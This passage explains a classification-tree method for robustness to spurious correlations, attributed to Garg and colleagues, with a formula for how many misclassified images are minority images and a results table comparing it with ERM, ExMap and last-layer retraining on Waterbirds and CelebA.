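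3. Train a separate output, or leaf, for each branch. Hard leaves get an extra layer, because their images are more difficult.
4. If a further split does not lower an estimate of worst-group accuracy by more than chance would explain, keep it. The estimate treats the branches as groups.

The division into easy and hard depends on the true label, so the network cannot repeat it on new images. Instead, all leaves score a new image, and the highest-scoring leaf determines the class. The network classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if one of the two waterbird leaves outscores both landbird leaves.

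The method relies on the first network making its mistakes mainly on minority images. Let ρ be the share of images whose background matches the label, and ε the share of predictions that do not follow the background. Garg and colleagues assume that ε is the same in all groups. The minority share among the misclassified images is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 95% and ε = 2%, 72% of the misclassified images are minority images, although these make up only 5% of the data. With ε = 10%, their share falls to 32%. The split is therefore useful only if the first network follows the background almost completely.

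Garg and colleagues also calculate the gain from using separate classifiers in a Gaussian example like the one above, with a core distance of 1 and a spurious distance of 2. Using one classifier for easy images and another for hard ones would lower the worse group's error by 14.6 points compared with a single classifier. This assumes that each image reaches the right classifier, which would require knowing its group. The real tree must choose a leaf without knowing the group, and Garg and colleagues say that their framework does not guarantee the best result.

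The table compares the tree with three other methods. ExMap also works without group labels. It clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a trained network's predictions and uses the clusters as groups.

| Method | Waterbirds: average | Worst | CelebA: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3 | 63.3 | 95.7 | 40.3 |
| ExMap | 96.0 | 92.5 | 91.8 | 84.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 96.7 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 86.9 |
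| Classification tree | 92.8 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.1 |

Compared with ERM, the tree loses 0.18 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds and 0.16 on CelebA for each point of worst-group accuracy it gains. ExMap is better than the tree on both measures on Waterbirds, and last-layer retraining is better on both datasets, though it uses group labels in the validation set. The tree's lower average on Waterbirds may partly reflect different weights, because the other rows come from earlier papers. On CelebA, where the choice of weights hardly matters, its average is still 2.7 points below that of last-layer retraining. On a set of handwritten digits in which one digit was rare, the tree was slightly worse than ERM on both measures.

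Its main advantage is that an image's leaf gives some indication of the image's group. The hard landbird leaf received 82.2% of landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird leaf received 74.4% of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard blond leaf received 73.3% of blond men. Maps for five random images per leaf suggested that the easy waterbird leaf responded to the water and the hard one to the bird's body.

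Being placed in a hard leaf is still weak evidence that a particular image belongs to a minority group. The easy landbird leaf kept 92.3% of landbirds on land, and the other 7.7% went to other leaves. With the group sizes of the Waterbirds training set, that would be about 269 images, while the hard landbird leaf would contain about 151 landbirds on water. If most of the 269 went to the hard landbird leaf, they would outnumber the minority images there.
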